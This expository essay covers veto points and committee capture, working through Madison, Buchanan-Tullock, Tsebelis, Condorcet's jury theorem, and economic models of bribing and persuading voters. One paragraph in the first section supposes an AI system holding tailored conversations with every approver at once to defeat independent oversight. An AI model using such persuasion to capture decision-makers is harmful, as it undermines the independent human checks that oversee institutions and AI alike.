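# Veto points and collective decisions as barriers to capture

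## The case for many approvers and the problem of shared errors

Many institutions split the power to decide among several people or bodies. In the United States, a bill ordinarily needs the consent of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, and a court may strike it down afterwards. Companies ask several officers to sign a large payment. Political scientists call each stage at which someone can stop a proposal a veto point. An approver is any person or body whose consent a decision needs. One of the oldest reasons for requiring many approvers is to prevent capture. Capture means gaining lasting control over an institution's decisions, by persuasion, payment, appointment or threat, so that the institution serves the captor instead of its mandate. On this view, capture becomes impractical when the captor must win over many people separately.

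Suppose the sponsor of a proposal, meaning the party that wants it approved, can get any one approver to consent wrongly with probability p. If the approvers' errors are independent, so that one approver's mistake does not make another's more likely, the sponsor wins over all n of them with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.3, a lone official gives way 30% of the time, three approvers all give way 2.7% of the time, and five all give way 0.24% of the time, or about once in 410 attempts. A sponsor who makes a hundred fresh attempts against five approvers has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once, but each added approver still cuts the chance of success on any one attempt by 70%.

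Multiplying the approvers' separate chances of error gives the chance that they all err only if their errors are independent. If one forged document, one persuasive advocate or one AI system reaches every approver, they may all err together, and the multiplication then gives far too low a figure.

### Madison's condition

The American form of the argument dates from February 1788, when James Madison was defending the draft US Constitution in the New York newspapers. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the two essays discussed here, but scholars generally credit Madison.) Madison (1788) wrote in *The Federalist 62* that a senate "doubles the security to the people", because a scheme of "usurpation or perfidy" would need the agreement of two distinct bodies, where the corruption of one would otherwise be enough. Under the pⁿ rule, "doubles" understates the gain at p = 0.3, where a second independent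 chamber cuts the sponsor's chance from 30% to 9%.

But Madison thought the chambers' independence depended on how different they were. He expected "sinister combinations" to become less likely as the "dissimilarity in the genius of the two bodies" grew, so he wanted the Constitution to distinguish the chambers in every way that still let them work together. By that reasoning, a second chamber that thought and felt exactly like the first would add no protection against such combinations.

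Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, had already described how to keep approvers apart. The members of each department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. The two branches of the legislature should be elected in different ways and act on different principles. Officeholders also need a personal motive to resist encroachment, which is why Madison wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He made an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and might have to be selected differently, and he expected permanent tenure to end any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. He admitted that the two chambers would always share some influences, because of their shared functions and "their common dependence on the society."

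Madison came closest to the modern claim in the same essay, where he hoped that an unjust majority would be "very improbable, if not impracticable". His hope rested on the number of separate interests in a large country and had little to do with offices. He was much less hopeful about a single assembly. In the essay on the Senate, he warned that numerous assemblies tend to yield to sudden passions and to be "seduced by factious leaders", so he did not count hundreds of legislators listening to the same speech as separate obstacles.

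### What each approver costs

Madison granted that a complicated check on legislation could be "injurious as well as beneficial". In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock represented this trade-off as two curves. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers one person choosing a decision rule, the number or share of votes needed to approve. The more votes the rule requires, the less that person expects to lose from decisions that others impose, and under unanimity the expected loss is zero. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort, which increase steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected loss and the time and effort of reaching agreement, and for most decisions it requires less than unanimity.

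The cost of deciding rises steeply because voters can hold out. A coalition under majority rule can replace a member who asks too much, but unanimity requires everyone's consent, so each voter has "a monopoly of an essential resource" and can demand most of the gain. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, Buchanan and Tullock point to towns where a zoning exception fails if 20% of the neighbouring owners object. Getting 80% of owners to agree is far easier than getting all of them. They add that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if the cost of deciding were the only consideration.

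If five approvers must all agree, and each independently recognises a good proposal 70% of the time, a good proposal will pass only 17% of the time. A rule strict enough to stop nearly every bad scheme will also stop most good ones, unless the approvers are very good judges or the sponsor can revise and try again.

In their chapter on *The Bicameral Legislature*, Buchanan and Tullock reach Madison's condition by a different argument: a second chamber is worthwhile only if it represents people on a significantly different basis from the first. In their example, 39,601 voters are arranged in a square of 199 by 199. Each row elects a member of one house and each column a member of the other. A coalition can control one house with bare majorities in a bare majority of districts, which takes 100 voters in each of 100 districts, or 10,000 in all, about a quarter of the electorate. Controlling both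 houses takes about 17,500 voters.

That increase assumes that the coalitions in the two houses only partly overlap. Each house still needs its 10,000 voters, and Buchanan and Tullock expect only about 2,500 to belong to both coalitions, roughly what chance would produce. If the same 10,000 people could serve in both, the second house would add no protection. Buchanan and Tullock thought such a coalition would not form because any member could hold out for more, since dropping one voter would mean dropping 99 others and rebuilding the whole bargain. The protection therefore depends on bargaining being difficult, and a sponsor who could easily negotiate with everyone at once would weaken it.

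### Counting approvers that matter

An organisation chart may show five approvers when a sponsor faces only two real obstacles. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory around this difference. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the existing policy. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

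Tsebelis also proposed an absorption rule for removing redundant players from the count. In its 1995 form, the rule merged veto players with the same position. The United States usually has three institutional veto players: the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis suggested counting them as one during the first hundred days of the New Deal because they agreed. Japan had one veto player while the Liberal Democratic Party controlled both chambers. After the party lost the upper chamber in July 1989 and took on two partners, Japan had three veto players, though their positions were close.

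In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) stated the general rule that a veto player whose preferences lie within the range of the others' adds no obstacle to change. Suppose three parties sit on a line from low to high public spending, and each prefers whichever option is nearer to its own position. Any change that both the low-spending and the high-spending party prefer to current policy will also suit the middle party, so giving the middle party a veto blocks nothing that the other two would have let through. The same holds when policy has several dimensions, provided the player's position lies inside the region enclosed by the others' positions. If one perfectly disciplined party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, Tsebelis would count a single veto player. Real American parties are less disciplined, and he described the three bodies under unified control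 in 1993–94 as close together but not identical.

The number of veto players can also depend on the route a sponsor takes. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances prepared by France's right-wing majority, the majority brought the same measures to parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Veto players also differ in power. The one that writes the proposal can choose the version it likes best from those the others would accept, so a captor who can win over only one body would do well to pick the drafter.

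Absorption concerns what approvers want, whereas the pⁿ argument concerns the mistakes they make, and approvers who want similar things can make different mistakes. A centrist committee that adds nothing to Tsebelis's count may still be the only one to phone a source and discover that a document is forged. Conversely, two parties that disagree about nearly everything can believe the same false report. Opposed interests give each side a motive to check, as Madison hoped, but they do not give it separate evidence.

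### Condorcet's theorem and the common cause

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows most clearly why separate evidence matters. It assumes that a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority, that each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that members' judgements are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 100%. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 84% in a group of five.

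A secret ballot does not deliver the independence this requires. *Jury Theorems*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent because no voter influences another. Jurors who never speak to one another have still heard the same witnesses, and they share a language, habits of reasoning and perhaps an overheated room. Each of these is a common cause, a single event or source that can make several checks fail together. According to Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), Condorcet's assumption requires that the latest common cause of all the votes be the truth itself, guilt or innocence. In a courtroom, arguably always, a shared body of evidence comes between the truth and the jurors' votes.

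Once the theorem allows for shared errors, even a very large group is no longer almost certain to be right. In the version that Dietrich and Spiekermann prefer, its reliability approaches the probability that the shared circumstances support the correct answer, plus half the probability that they support neither answer. If the evidence is misleading one time in ten, the majority of a million jurors who share it will be wrong roughly one time in ten or more.

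The objection to pⁿ has the same structure. Let c be the probability that a common cause wins every approver at once. When no common cause operates, the sponsor wins each approver independently with probability p′. The chance of winning all n is

c + (1 − c)p′ⁿ

As n grows, p′ⁿ shrinks towards zero while c stays put, so no number of approvers can bring the sponsor's chance below c.

For a fair comparison, each approver alone should be as easy to win as before, so the overall chance of winning one, c + (1 − c)p′, stays at 0.3. If c is 0.1, then p′ is about 0.22, and the sponsor wins all five approvers about 10% of the time, roughly forty times as often as if the approvers were independent.

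| Approvers | Chance of winning all, independent errors | Chance of winning all, c = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% | 41 |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.00% | about 17,000 |

Going from five approvers to ten achieves almost nothing here, while halving c roughly halves the sponsor's chance. The usual measure of how far approvers tend to be wrong on the same occasions is the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. In this model ρ equals c(1 − p′)/p, or about 0.26. Much weaker dependence still does damage. With c at 0.01, ρ is only about 0.02, a figure that a modest study could easily miss, yet the chance of winning all five is 1.2%, five times the independent figure. (Statisticians sometimes express the loss as an "effective" number of approvers smaller than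 the nominal one.)

Engineers have met this problem in machines. They build in redundant checks so that the failure of one does not let an error through, but a fault shared by the checks can defeat them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such faults to the American nuclear industry's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Common Cause (i.e., Dependent) Failures*, course notes on reliability, puts the chance that four components all fail at roughly the product of their separate chances plus the chance of the common cause. The common cause is often about as likely as the failure of any one component. The product is then negligible, and the common cause accounts for nearly all the risk.

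The formula makes the harsh assumption that every approver gives way when the common cause strikes. Suppose instead that proposals vary in how convincing they are, so an approver's chance of giving way differs from one proposal to the next. Let that chance follow a beta distribution with an average of 0.3 and enough spread to produce the same ρ of 0.26. Both approvers in a pair still give way 14.4% of the time, as in the table, but the sponsor now wins over all five only 4% of the time and all ten only 1.2% of the time. Four per cent is still sixteen times the figure for independent approvers, but each added approver lowers the sponsor's chance further, slowly and with no floor. The value of a tenth approver therefore depends on whether anything could win over all ten at once, which can't be determined from the correlation between pairs.

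The effect of shared errors also depends on the decision rule. If the sponsor needs only three votes of five, independent approvers let a bad proposal through 16.3% of the time, and the common cause with c = 0.1 raises this only to 16.9%. Shared errors do the most harm under unanimity, where independent approvers would give the most protection. They also remove the protection of majority rule in very large bodies, where the chance of passing a bad proposal would fall towards zero if approvers were independent.

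### Approving and blocking

So far the sponsor has wanted something approved and needed to win every veto player, but a party that wants to block a measure needs to win only one. At p = 0.3, a blocker facing a measure that requires five independent approvals succeeds 83% of the time. The common cause with c = 0.1 lowers that to 74%, because the blocker's successes now cluster on the same occasions, when one would have been enough.

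Veto points protect whatever policy is already in force, good or bad. A company that wants a new subsidy must win approval at every one, while a company that wants to remain unregulated can concentrate on the approver who is easiest to influence. Tsebelis notes that ending a filibuster in the US Senate takes three-fifths of the votes, so a minority of about forty senators can stop a bill. Buchanan and Tullock's hold-out problem also makes policy harder to change, because an approver with a veto can demand something in return for consent, whether or not the proposal is good.

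Having many veto players can also entrench a capture that has already happened. Tsebelis argued that a court interpreting statutes has more freedom when the legislature is divided. If a ruling falls within the range of the veto players' preferences, at least one of them will prefer it to the proposed correction and can block the change. He had in mind courts acting on their own judgement, but a captured court would have the same protection, as would a captured agency with the power to make rules that only new legislation could reverse.

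### Four ways to win an approver

How far we can rely on approvers' independence depends on the means of capture. Persuasion is the easiest to use on several approvers, because an argument or a false document takes almost no effort to reuse once someone has made it. Separate elections and salaries do little against persuasion if every approver reads the same briefing. An approver with another source of information helps, as does an opponent with the time and standing to reply.

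Bribery works differently because money spent on one approver is not available for the next, and each additional bribe creates another person who might talk. The obstacles can therefore grow faster than simple multiplication suggests. That can change if payment of a bribe depends on how the others vote. It can also change if one body controls all the approvers' pay, which is why Madison thought judges' independence would be "merely nominal" if the legislature controlled theirs.

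Appointing loyalists raises p, the probability that each approver complies. If one appointing power fills five seats with loyalists who each comply 90% of the time, all five comply 59% of the time, even if their errors are independent. The appointments are the common cause, and they are made before any proposal arrives. Filling all the seats this way is usually slow, though, because terms end on different dates and different electorates or officials may control the seats.

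Someone with the means to punish only one approver can still threaten many, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Punishing a single judge also warns every judge who hears of it. But the threatener may be unable to punish everyone, so each approver's fear depends partly on whether they expect the others to yield. As a result, both resistance and surrender can spread among approvers.

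An AI system could in principle help with any of the four, but persuasion threatens approvers' independence most directly, since copies of one model can hold a separate, tailored conversation with every approver at once. Experiments are needed to measure how often people give way in such conversations. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI and argues that oversight requires people who can evaluate a system independently, which becomes harder as the system's abilities outgrow theirs. Rost expects this problem to be worst where overseers must follow the system's reasoning, and milder where they can intervene from outside it. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If it holds, approvers chosen by different electorates and paid from different budgets could still all be unable to find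 the flaw in the same argument. A fixed spending limit or a compulsory waiting period would not depend on their ability to find it.

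## Models of bribing and persuading a committee

The pⁿ argument treats each approver in isolation. But committee members know that their colleagues are also voting, and a sponsor can exploit that knowledge. Economists have shown how in models where a single outsider seeks a committee's approval and can either pay the members or choose what evidence they see.

### Paying for decisive votes

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2007) shows that bribing seven people can cost almost nothing, though one might expect it to cost more than bribing one. In a version of Dal Bó's example, enlarged from three neighbours to seven, a developer wants to buy a green area that the neighbours own together, and four votes are enough to approve the sale. Each neighbour would lose the equivalent of $10,000 if the sale went through, so all seven oppose it.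 The developer promises each of them $1 for a yes vote, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

Each neighbour can consider how the other six might vote. The sale fails if two or fewer of them vote yes and goes through if four or more do, whatever she does. In either case, voting yes earns her $1. If exactly three others vote yes, her own yes completes the sale and costs her $10,000, but the developer then owes her $10,001. Voting yes therefore always leaves her $1 better off, and the same is true for the other six. All seven vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays $7 for a sale that costs the neighbours $70,000.

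A lone owner with the same loss would have held out for $10,000. The neighbours can't protect themselves by agreeing to vote no, because the promise isn't binding and each still gains a dollar by breaking it. The developer needs to make offers to only five of the seven, since any one of the five could drop out and the other four would still carry the sale.

The developer needs at least one more yes vote than the rule requires, which is impossible under unanimity. If all seven members must consent, every yes vote is decisive and the bribes cost $70,007. Dal Bó's result holds for every decision rule short of unanimity, so raising the requirement from four votes to six doesn't change the cost, but raising it from six to seven multiplies the cost by about ten thousand.

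The trick depends on several assumptions. The developer must see how everyone voted. The neighbours must believe the developer would keep its promise, even though it would owe $40,004 if exactly four of them voted yes. Dal Bó suggests that a company facing one committee after another might keep its word to protect its reputation. The neighbours must care about the outcome and the money but not about how they themselves vote. Finally, no one else can be bidding against the developer. Dal Bó notes that a second briber ends free capture, though it can return if entering the contest costs a rival even a little.

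Dal Bó also suggests that the model may explain why political favours seem cheap, citing an estimate that some American interest groups received benefits worth around ten thousand times their spending. That figure is weak evidence for decisive-vote bribes in particular, because favours would also look cheap if lobbyists could make take-it-or-leave-it offers, or if legislators had meant to grant the favours anyway.

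### Hiding the votes, or the voters

A secret ballot stops the developer from rewarding decisive votes, because outsiders cannot identify them. The developer's best remaining option is to promise certain members a payment if the sale goes through. Dal Bó proved that the briber must then compensate a bare majority in full, which here means paying four of the seven neighbours a total of $40,000. The total is the same when votes are public but the briber can only offer members a fixed sum for a yes vote.

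When members answer to constituents who punish bad votes, public voting lets those constituents remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones. Dal Bó compares the bribes needed under public and secret voting for three members and a majority of two. Suppose that approval still costs each member $10,000, and that being caught voting yes costs a further $3,000 in lost prospects. With public votes, the briber can use decisive-vote offers to avoid paying for the $10,000 and has to cover only the $3,000 for each of three members, or $9,000 in all. With secret votes, constituents who see a bad proposal pass cannot tell who sold out, so they replace everyone. The briber must then cover both losses for two members, or $26,000, so secrecy protects better in this case. Once the penalty for a bad vote exceeds $20,000, the total bribe is the same under both systems, and public voting is better because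 constituents can tell which members to remove. That assumes they can recognise a bad proposal.

Committees have other defences in the same model. Members who could sign binding contracts with one another, or who belong to a disciplined party, could fine anyone who voted yes. A committee could also keep the right to switch to unanimity after hearing the offers, which rules out free capture. But if the switch needs everyone's agreement, the briber can block it by paying one member $10,000. If any single member can trigger it, the briber must compensate all seven, but then each member holds a veto and can hold out for favours. If two of the seven refuse all bribes, the committee doesn't need unanimity, because requiring five votes makes every purchasable vote decisive.

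Enlarging a committee can make it cheaper to bribe, as Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) find in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*. In their model, the cheapest set of bribes that guarantees passage consists of small public offers to a large majority. Each member accepts because she expects the proposal to pass without her vote. Making votes transparent or having members vote in sequence also lowers the briber's cost, while combining a demanding majority requirement with diverse members raises it.

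Venice concealed both who would elect its head of state, the doge, and how each elector voted. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, lots drawn in its Great Council picked 30 men, and a second draw cut them to 9. Those 9 elected 40, whom a draw cut to 12; the 12 elected 25, cut to 9; the 9 elected 45, cut to 11; and the 11 elected the 41 men who chose the doge, who needed at least 25 votes. Nobody could know the final 41 until shortly before they voted, so anyone paying bribes in advance would have had to bribe a large part of the council and would have wasted most of the money. The lots would have been much less effective against a sponsor with a persuasive story, because if the story had already spread through the whole council, the 41 would have heard it whoever they turned out to be.

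### Choosing the evidence

A sponsor who pays nobody can still decide what the committee sees. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) asked when one person can change another's action in this way. In their framework, the sponsor chooses a test, reveals how it works before anyone knows the result, and cannot falsify the result. The listener knows how lenient the test is and updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, but the sponsor can still gain by picking a test that passes all the good projects and a carefully chosen share of the bad ones.

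Suppose a project has a 0.3 probability of being good, and all five members of a committee must approve it. Each member approves if she thinks the project is at least 50% likely to be good. Without outside influence, they would reject it.

Suppose first that the sponsor commissions a single public test, which passes every good project and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Of 100 projects, 30 are good and pass, and 30 of the 70 bad ones also pass. A member who sees a pass is exactly 50% sure that the project is good, which is enough for her and the other members to approve it. The sponsor therefore wins 60% of the time. Adding members with the same standard makes no difference, because they see the same result and draw the same conclusion.

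If each member instead has her own equally lenient test, with independent errors, and judges only by its result, a bad project passes all five tests with probability (3/7)⁵, or 1.4%. The sponsor wins approval about 31% of the time, and almost every approved project is good.

But a thoughtful member may reason further. Under unanimity, her vote matters only if the other four approve, and they will approve only if their tests came out well. So she can ask how likely the project is to be good given five passes instead of one, which economists call strategic voting. The sponsor can then loosen every test until each passes 84% of bad projects, because all five together still pass only three-sevenths of them. A pass on her own test now leaves a member just 34% sure that the project is good, but she approves anyway because she trusts the other four, and the sponsor's chance of approval returns to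 60%.

| Members | Approval if each judges alone | Approval if each relies on the others | How sure each is from her own test, when relying on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 60% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 60% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 31.0% | 60% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 60% | 31.8% |

Each added member who relies on the rest lets the sponsor weaken everyone's test a little more. With ten members, a pass raises each member's confidence that the project is good from 30% to less than 32%, and they all still vote yes. Their logic is sound, but relying on each other's checks removes the protection that separate checks would have given. If a good project earns the committee $1 million and a bad one loses it $1 million, members gain about $290,000 per proposal on average when they judge alone and nothing when they rely on one another.

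Having members judge alone works only if their tests must also be independent. Otherwise, a sponsor could privately give all five members the result of the same test, and they would approve together 60% of the time even though none of them considered the others.

### Persuasion cascades

Members in the example get their evidence without effort, but reading a sponsor's report takes work. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) studies what happens when the sponsor decides who receives the report and in what order. A member who reads it learns for certain whether she would benefit from the project.

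Suppose two members, Ann and Bob, must both approve a project. Each gains 1 from an approved project that suits them and loses 1 from one that doesn't, and reading about it lowers their payoff by 0.1. In Caillaud and Tirole's model, such a member is willing to approve without reading if she is at least 50% sure of benefiting, but she prefers to read first unless she is more than 90% sure. If she is less than 10% sure, she neither reads nor approves. Ann is initially 40% sure of benefiting, and Bob is 30% sure.

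If their interests are unrelated, Bob learns nothing from Ann's approval. Both must read the report, and the project passes only when it suits both, which happens 12% of the time. Suppose instead that every project that suits Bob also suits Ann. Once Ann has read the report and approved, Bob's chance of benefiting rises from 30% to 75%, so he approves without reading it. The sponsor needs to convince only Ann, and the project passes 40% of the time. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

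Between these extremes, the sponsor's chance rises in jumps. Suppose the two members' interests are linked in this way with probability w and are otherwise unrelated. When w is below about 17%, both must read the report. Between 17% and 44%, Bob's approval is enough to persuade Ann, but hers is not enough to persuade him, so the sponsor lets Bob read it and wins 30% of the time. Above 44%, Ann's approval is enough to persuade Bob. Caillaud and Tirole proved that making the members more like-minded never hurts the sponsor if each member's own chance of benefiting stays the same. They extended the result to larger committees of interchangeable members that must decide unanimously, where the sponsor has just enough members read the report to persuade the rest.

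This gives Madison's "dissimilarity" a different justification. Like-minded members are easier to win over because each gives more weight to an endorsement from someone who wants the same things.

The sponsor does worse if Ann starts at 95% instead of 40%. She is then so keen that she reads nothing, so Bob learns nothing from her endorsement and the sponsor is back to convincing Bob, at 30%. An extra veto can also help the sponsor. If Bob starts at 8% and decides alone, he won't even open the report. If Ann, starting at 15%, must also approve, her approval raises Bob's chance to 53%, and the project passes 15% of the time.

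The sponsor can do better still by keeping members unsure who has read its report. Suppose Ann and Bob each start with a 40% chance that the project suits them, and learning that it suits one raises the other's chance to 80%. If the sponsor openly has one of them read the report, it wins 40% of the time. Instead, it can draw lots in secret so that only Ann reads it about 31% of the time, only Bob reads it about 31% of the time, and otherwise neither does. A member who doesn't get the report approves because they think it likely enough that the other has read it. The sponsor now wins 62.5% of the time, and in more than a third of cases both members approve without either having read the report, even though each has a full veto.

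Ann and Bob could defeat this scheme by asking each other before voting whether they have read the report. Asking does not stop an ordinary cascade, in which Ann has read the report and Bob already assumes she has.

### Whose concerns the evidence covers

Approvers often have different jobs. One regulator may look at safety and another at competition, and a project can be good on one count and bad on the other. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) compares two ways of informing such a group when all must approve. Under individual persuasion, each member's evidence depends only on how the project affects her own concerns, while under general persuasion it can also depend on how the project affects the other members' concerns.

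The difference is large when the members' concerns are unrelated. In the earlier example, five members each needed to be 50% sure. If the project is instead good for each one separately, with probability 0.3, a sponsor using individual evidence wins each member 60% of the time, independently. It therefore wins all five 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵), in line with the pⁿ argument.

With general evidence, the sponsor can commission one overall assessment. Suppose the assessment recommends approval whenever the project is good for at least three members, and 74% of the time when it is good for exactly two. On average, half the members benefit from an approved project, but no member can tell whether she is one of them. Each is therefore 50% sure that she benefits, and all five approve. The sponsor wins 39% of the time, five times as often. The committee would block most of these projects if it had each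 member's own staff assess her area and kept their findings separate.

Bardhi and Guo found that the sponsor never does worse with general evidence than with individual evidence, and that both give it the same chance of approval when the members' interests are sufficiently correlated. If their interests coincide completely, only the most demanding member matters, since whatever satisfies her satisfies everyone. With moderate correlation and individual evidence, the most lenient members may approve automatically, while the strictest may learn exactly how the project affects them. The sponsor informs the strict members this well because their approval makes the others willing to approve. Bardhi and Guo also proved that, under unanimity, the sponsor can use messages drawn independently for each member, given all the members' situations, to match anything general persuasion achieves. The return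 to 60% in the worked example is a simple case of this.

The most demanding member weakly prefers individual evidence, but the others may disagree about which method is better for them.

### Private messages under majority rule

Under majority rule, unlike unanimity, the sponsor can win over different members on different occasions. In the earlier example of a project that is good or bad for everyone, suppose three votes out of five are enough. With independent tests and members who judge alone, the sponsor wins 56% of the time, not much less than with a public test. If it can coordinate the private messages, it wins 80% of the time, because it no longer sends favourable messages when it won't get three votes. It sends everyone good news about good projects. For five in seven bad projects, it picks three members at random and sends good news only to them. Each member still receives good news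 about three-sevenths of bad projects, as before, so when she gets good news she is still 50% sure the project is good, and approves.

Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) showed in *Persuading Voters* that if voters ignore one another's votes, a computer can efficiently find the best private messages to send them, even in large electorates. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method can guarantee a public message within any factor of the best one. Both problems are trivial with five people and two possible states of the world.

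Strategic members can be far worse at resisting this. Suppose that 99% of the time the sponsor recommends approval to all five members without looking at the project. The other 1% of the time it looks, and it recommends rejection to everyone if the project is bad and approval to exactly three members if the project is good. A member who receives a recommendation to approve knows that the sponsor probably hasn't looked. But when it hasn't, the other four are approving anyway and her vote changes nothing. Her vote matters only when exactly two others approve, which happens only when the project is good. So she votes yes, and the project passes 99.3% of the time.

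This form of persuasion works like Dal Bó's bribe, but with information in place of money. Both rely on spare votes, so both fail under unanimity, where there are none. Bardhi and Guo found that the sponsor can be certain of approval under every non-unanimous rule if it may use general evidence, but not if each member's evidence must depend only on her own situation.

Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, exclude such schemes by assuming that a message that persuades more members must also be stronger evidence overall. They still prove that, under any rule short of unanimity, private correlated messages work better than public ones when members have different standards of proof. In their three-member case, two votes are enough to pass a proposal. If the proposal is good half the time and the members need to be 60%, 67% and 75% sure it is good, the best public message wins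 75% of the time and the best private scheme wins 77.8%.

The sponsor gains because any public message that wins the second member would convince the first, who is easiest to persuade, more than necessary. The private scheme makes use of that excess. It sometimes recommends approval to the second and third members, only when the proposal is good, and sometimes to the first and third, only when it is bad. The third member cannot tell which of the others is voting with her. The scheme would fail if she could ask, and Chan and colleagues note that private persuasion does no better than public persuasion when members can compare messages freely. The advantage also disappears if all the members have the same standard.

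A personal cost of voting yes offers some protection against persuasion, as it did against bribes. In *Pivotal persuasion*, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied majority votes in which supporting the sponsor is costly to the voter. The sponsor can still gain by sending private messages that exploit differences in those costs. But Chan and colleagues found in the 2018 working paper that approval can't be certain unless at least one voter, deciding alone, would have supported the proposal without persuasion.

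### Very large electorates

Condorcet's theorem suggests that a persuader should have less influence over a large electorate, provided that voters also have information of their own. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, examined an election between policies A and B in which voters have varied preferences and each receives an independent private clue about which policy is better. Without a persuader, the majority almost always chooses what it would have chosen if everyone had known the truth. In a large electorate, a persuader can't change that with public messages or with independent private ones.

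Heese and Lauermann proved that a sponsor can sway a large electorate by sending voters correlated private messages. For any outcome the sponsor wants in each state of the world, there is a messaging scheme and an equilibrium (a pattern of voting in which nobody would gain by voting differently) in which that outcome wins with probability approaching 100% as the electorate grows. The sponsor doesn't need to know the voters' preferences or clues, so long as neither side's committed partisans are expected to form a majority.

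With this scheme, the sponsor can even get voters to elect the worse policy by telling them the truth. Almost always, the sponsor truthfully tells everyone which policy is better. Very rarely, it sends nearly everyone an uninformative message and tells a handful of people the opposite of the truth. A voter who hears "A" knows that her vote matters only if the others tie. If everyone had heard "A", the vote would have been lopsided, so a tie suggests the rare case, in which hearing "A" means that B is better. She therefore votes for B, and so does everyone else who reasons as she does.

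Few citizens are likely to vote like this. Heese and Lauermann report that the method still works when a large share of voters simply follow their beliefs, and that it works in fairly small electorates. But they also prove that the same messages allow another equilibrium, in which the majority chooses correctly. So the theorem shows that having many voters doesn't guarantee protection from manipulation, and it doesn't estimate how often the method would work in a real electorate.

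### Which decision rule protects best

When a sponsor controls the evidence, a stricter decision rule can protect members by forcing the sponsor to supply better evidence. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies public tests under every rule from one vote to unanimity. In one example, a committee of three faces three equally likely situations, and in each the proposal means a gain of 1.1 for a different member and a loss of 1 for each of the other two. With no evidence, or with full evidence, a majority would reject it. The sponsor runs a test that only rules out one situation. Two members then have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they approve. The proposal always passes, and every member loses 0.3 on average.

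Alonso and Câmara proved that under unanimity, the sponsor's test leaves every member at least as well off as having no test. Under a rule requiring k votes, where k is less than the full membership, at most k − 1 members can gain from the test. If simple majority rule would have rejected the proposal without a test, a majority of members therefore like unanimity at least as well as majority rule. When members agree on which situations make the proposal better, and would agree on whether to approve it if they knew the truth, each extra vote the rule requires, up to unanimity, leaves every member at least as well off.

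That is a much more favourable view of unanimity than Buchanan and Tullock's, largely because nobody in the model can hold out for favours. The sponsor can also respond to a stricter rule with a more informative test, which a real sponsor may be unable to produce.

Members could in theory get the same benefit by vowing to reject anything short of full evidence, but a voting rule is easier to enforce. Alonso and Câmara point out that members would break the vow, because a majority would want to approve when faced with a very good but imperfect test.

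Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, models a committee whose members can do their own research, at a cost, after a lobbyist presents public evidence. All members want to approve good policies and reject bad ones, but they differ in how sure they need to be. The best arrangement is to let the most demanding member decide alone. No other voting system approves good policies more often or bad ones less often, and none lowers any member's research costs, so requiring more approvers gives no extra protection in this model. The lobbyist gives the most demanding member enough evidence that she has no reason to look further, and the same evidence would discourage research in any committee. The result assumes simultaneous votes and the equilibrium that the lobbyist likes best. It also assumes that the strictest member stays strict, but a captor who could pay or replace members would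 need to target only her.

### Commitment, opponents and unknown methods

Most of these models let the sponsor commit to its test in advance and report the result truthfully. The worked example depends on that commitment. Without it, a sponsor who always wants approval and can lie without penalty will report a pass every time, so members will ignore the report and approve nothing. Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, found that persuasion still works even when the sponsor can lie without penalty, provided it would lose from some projects and so would rather drop them. With several approvers, it then has to persuade only the one least likely to accept. Heese and Lauermann's scheme also needs almost no commitment power. So the assumption matters most for a sponsor who wants its project whatever its merits, which is the usual case in capture. Such a sponsor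 needs an auditor, a published protocol or a reputation worth keeping to make its reports credible.

The models also usually have no rival persuader, and Caillaud and Tirole name competing sponsors as an open problem. The five-member example suggests why adding an opponent may help little. Suppose everyone knows that an opponent will expose half of all bad projects before the vote. The sponsor can then use a looser public test that passes six-sevenths of bad projects, since the opponent will catch half of those. Members who see a pass and no exposure are still 50% sure the project is good, and the sponsor still wins 60% of the time. The opponent lowers the sponsor's chance of winning only by catching more than four-sevenths of bad projects. If the opponent catches 80%, that chance falls to 44%. An opponent the sponsor did not expect would help more, because the sponsor would not have loosened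 the test. Experiments, including those with rival AI persuaders, would need to test whether people really weigh two sides this way.

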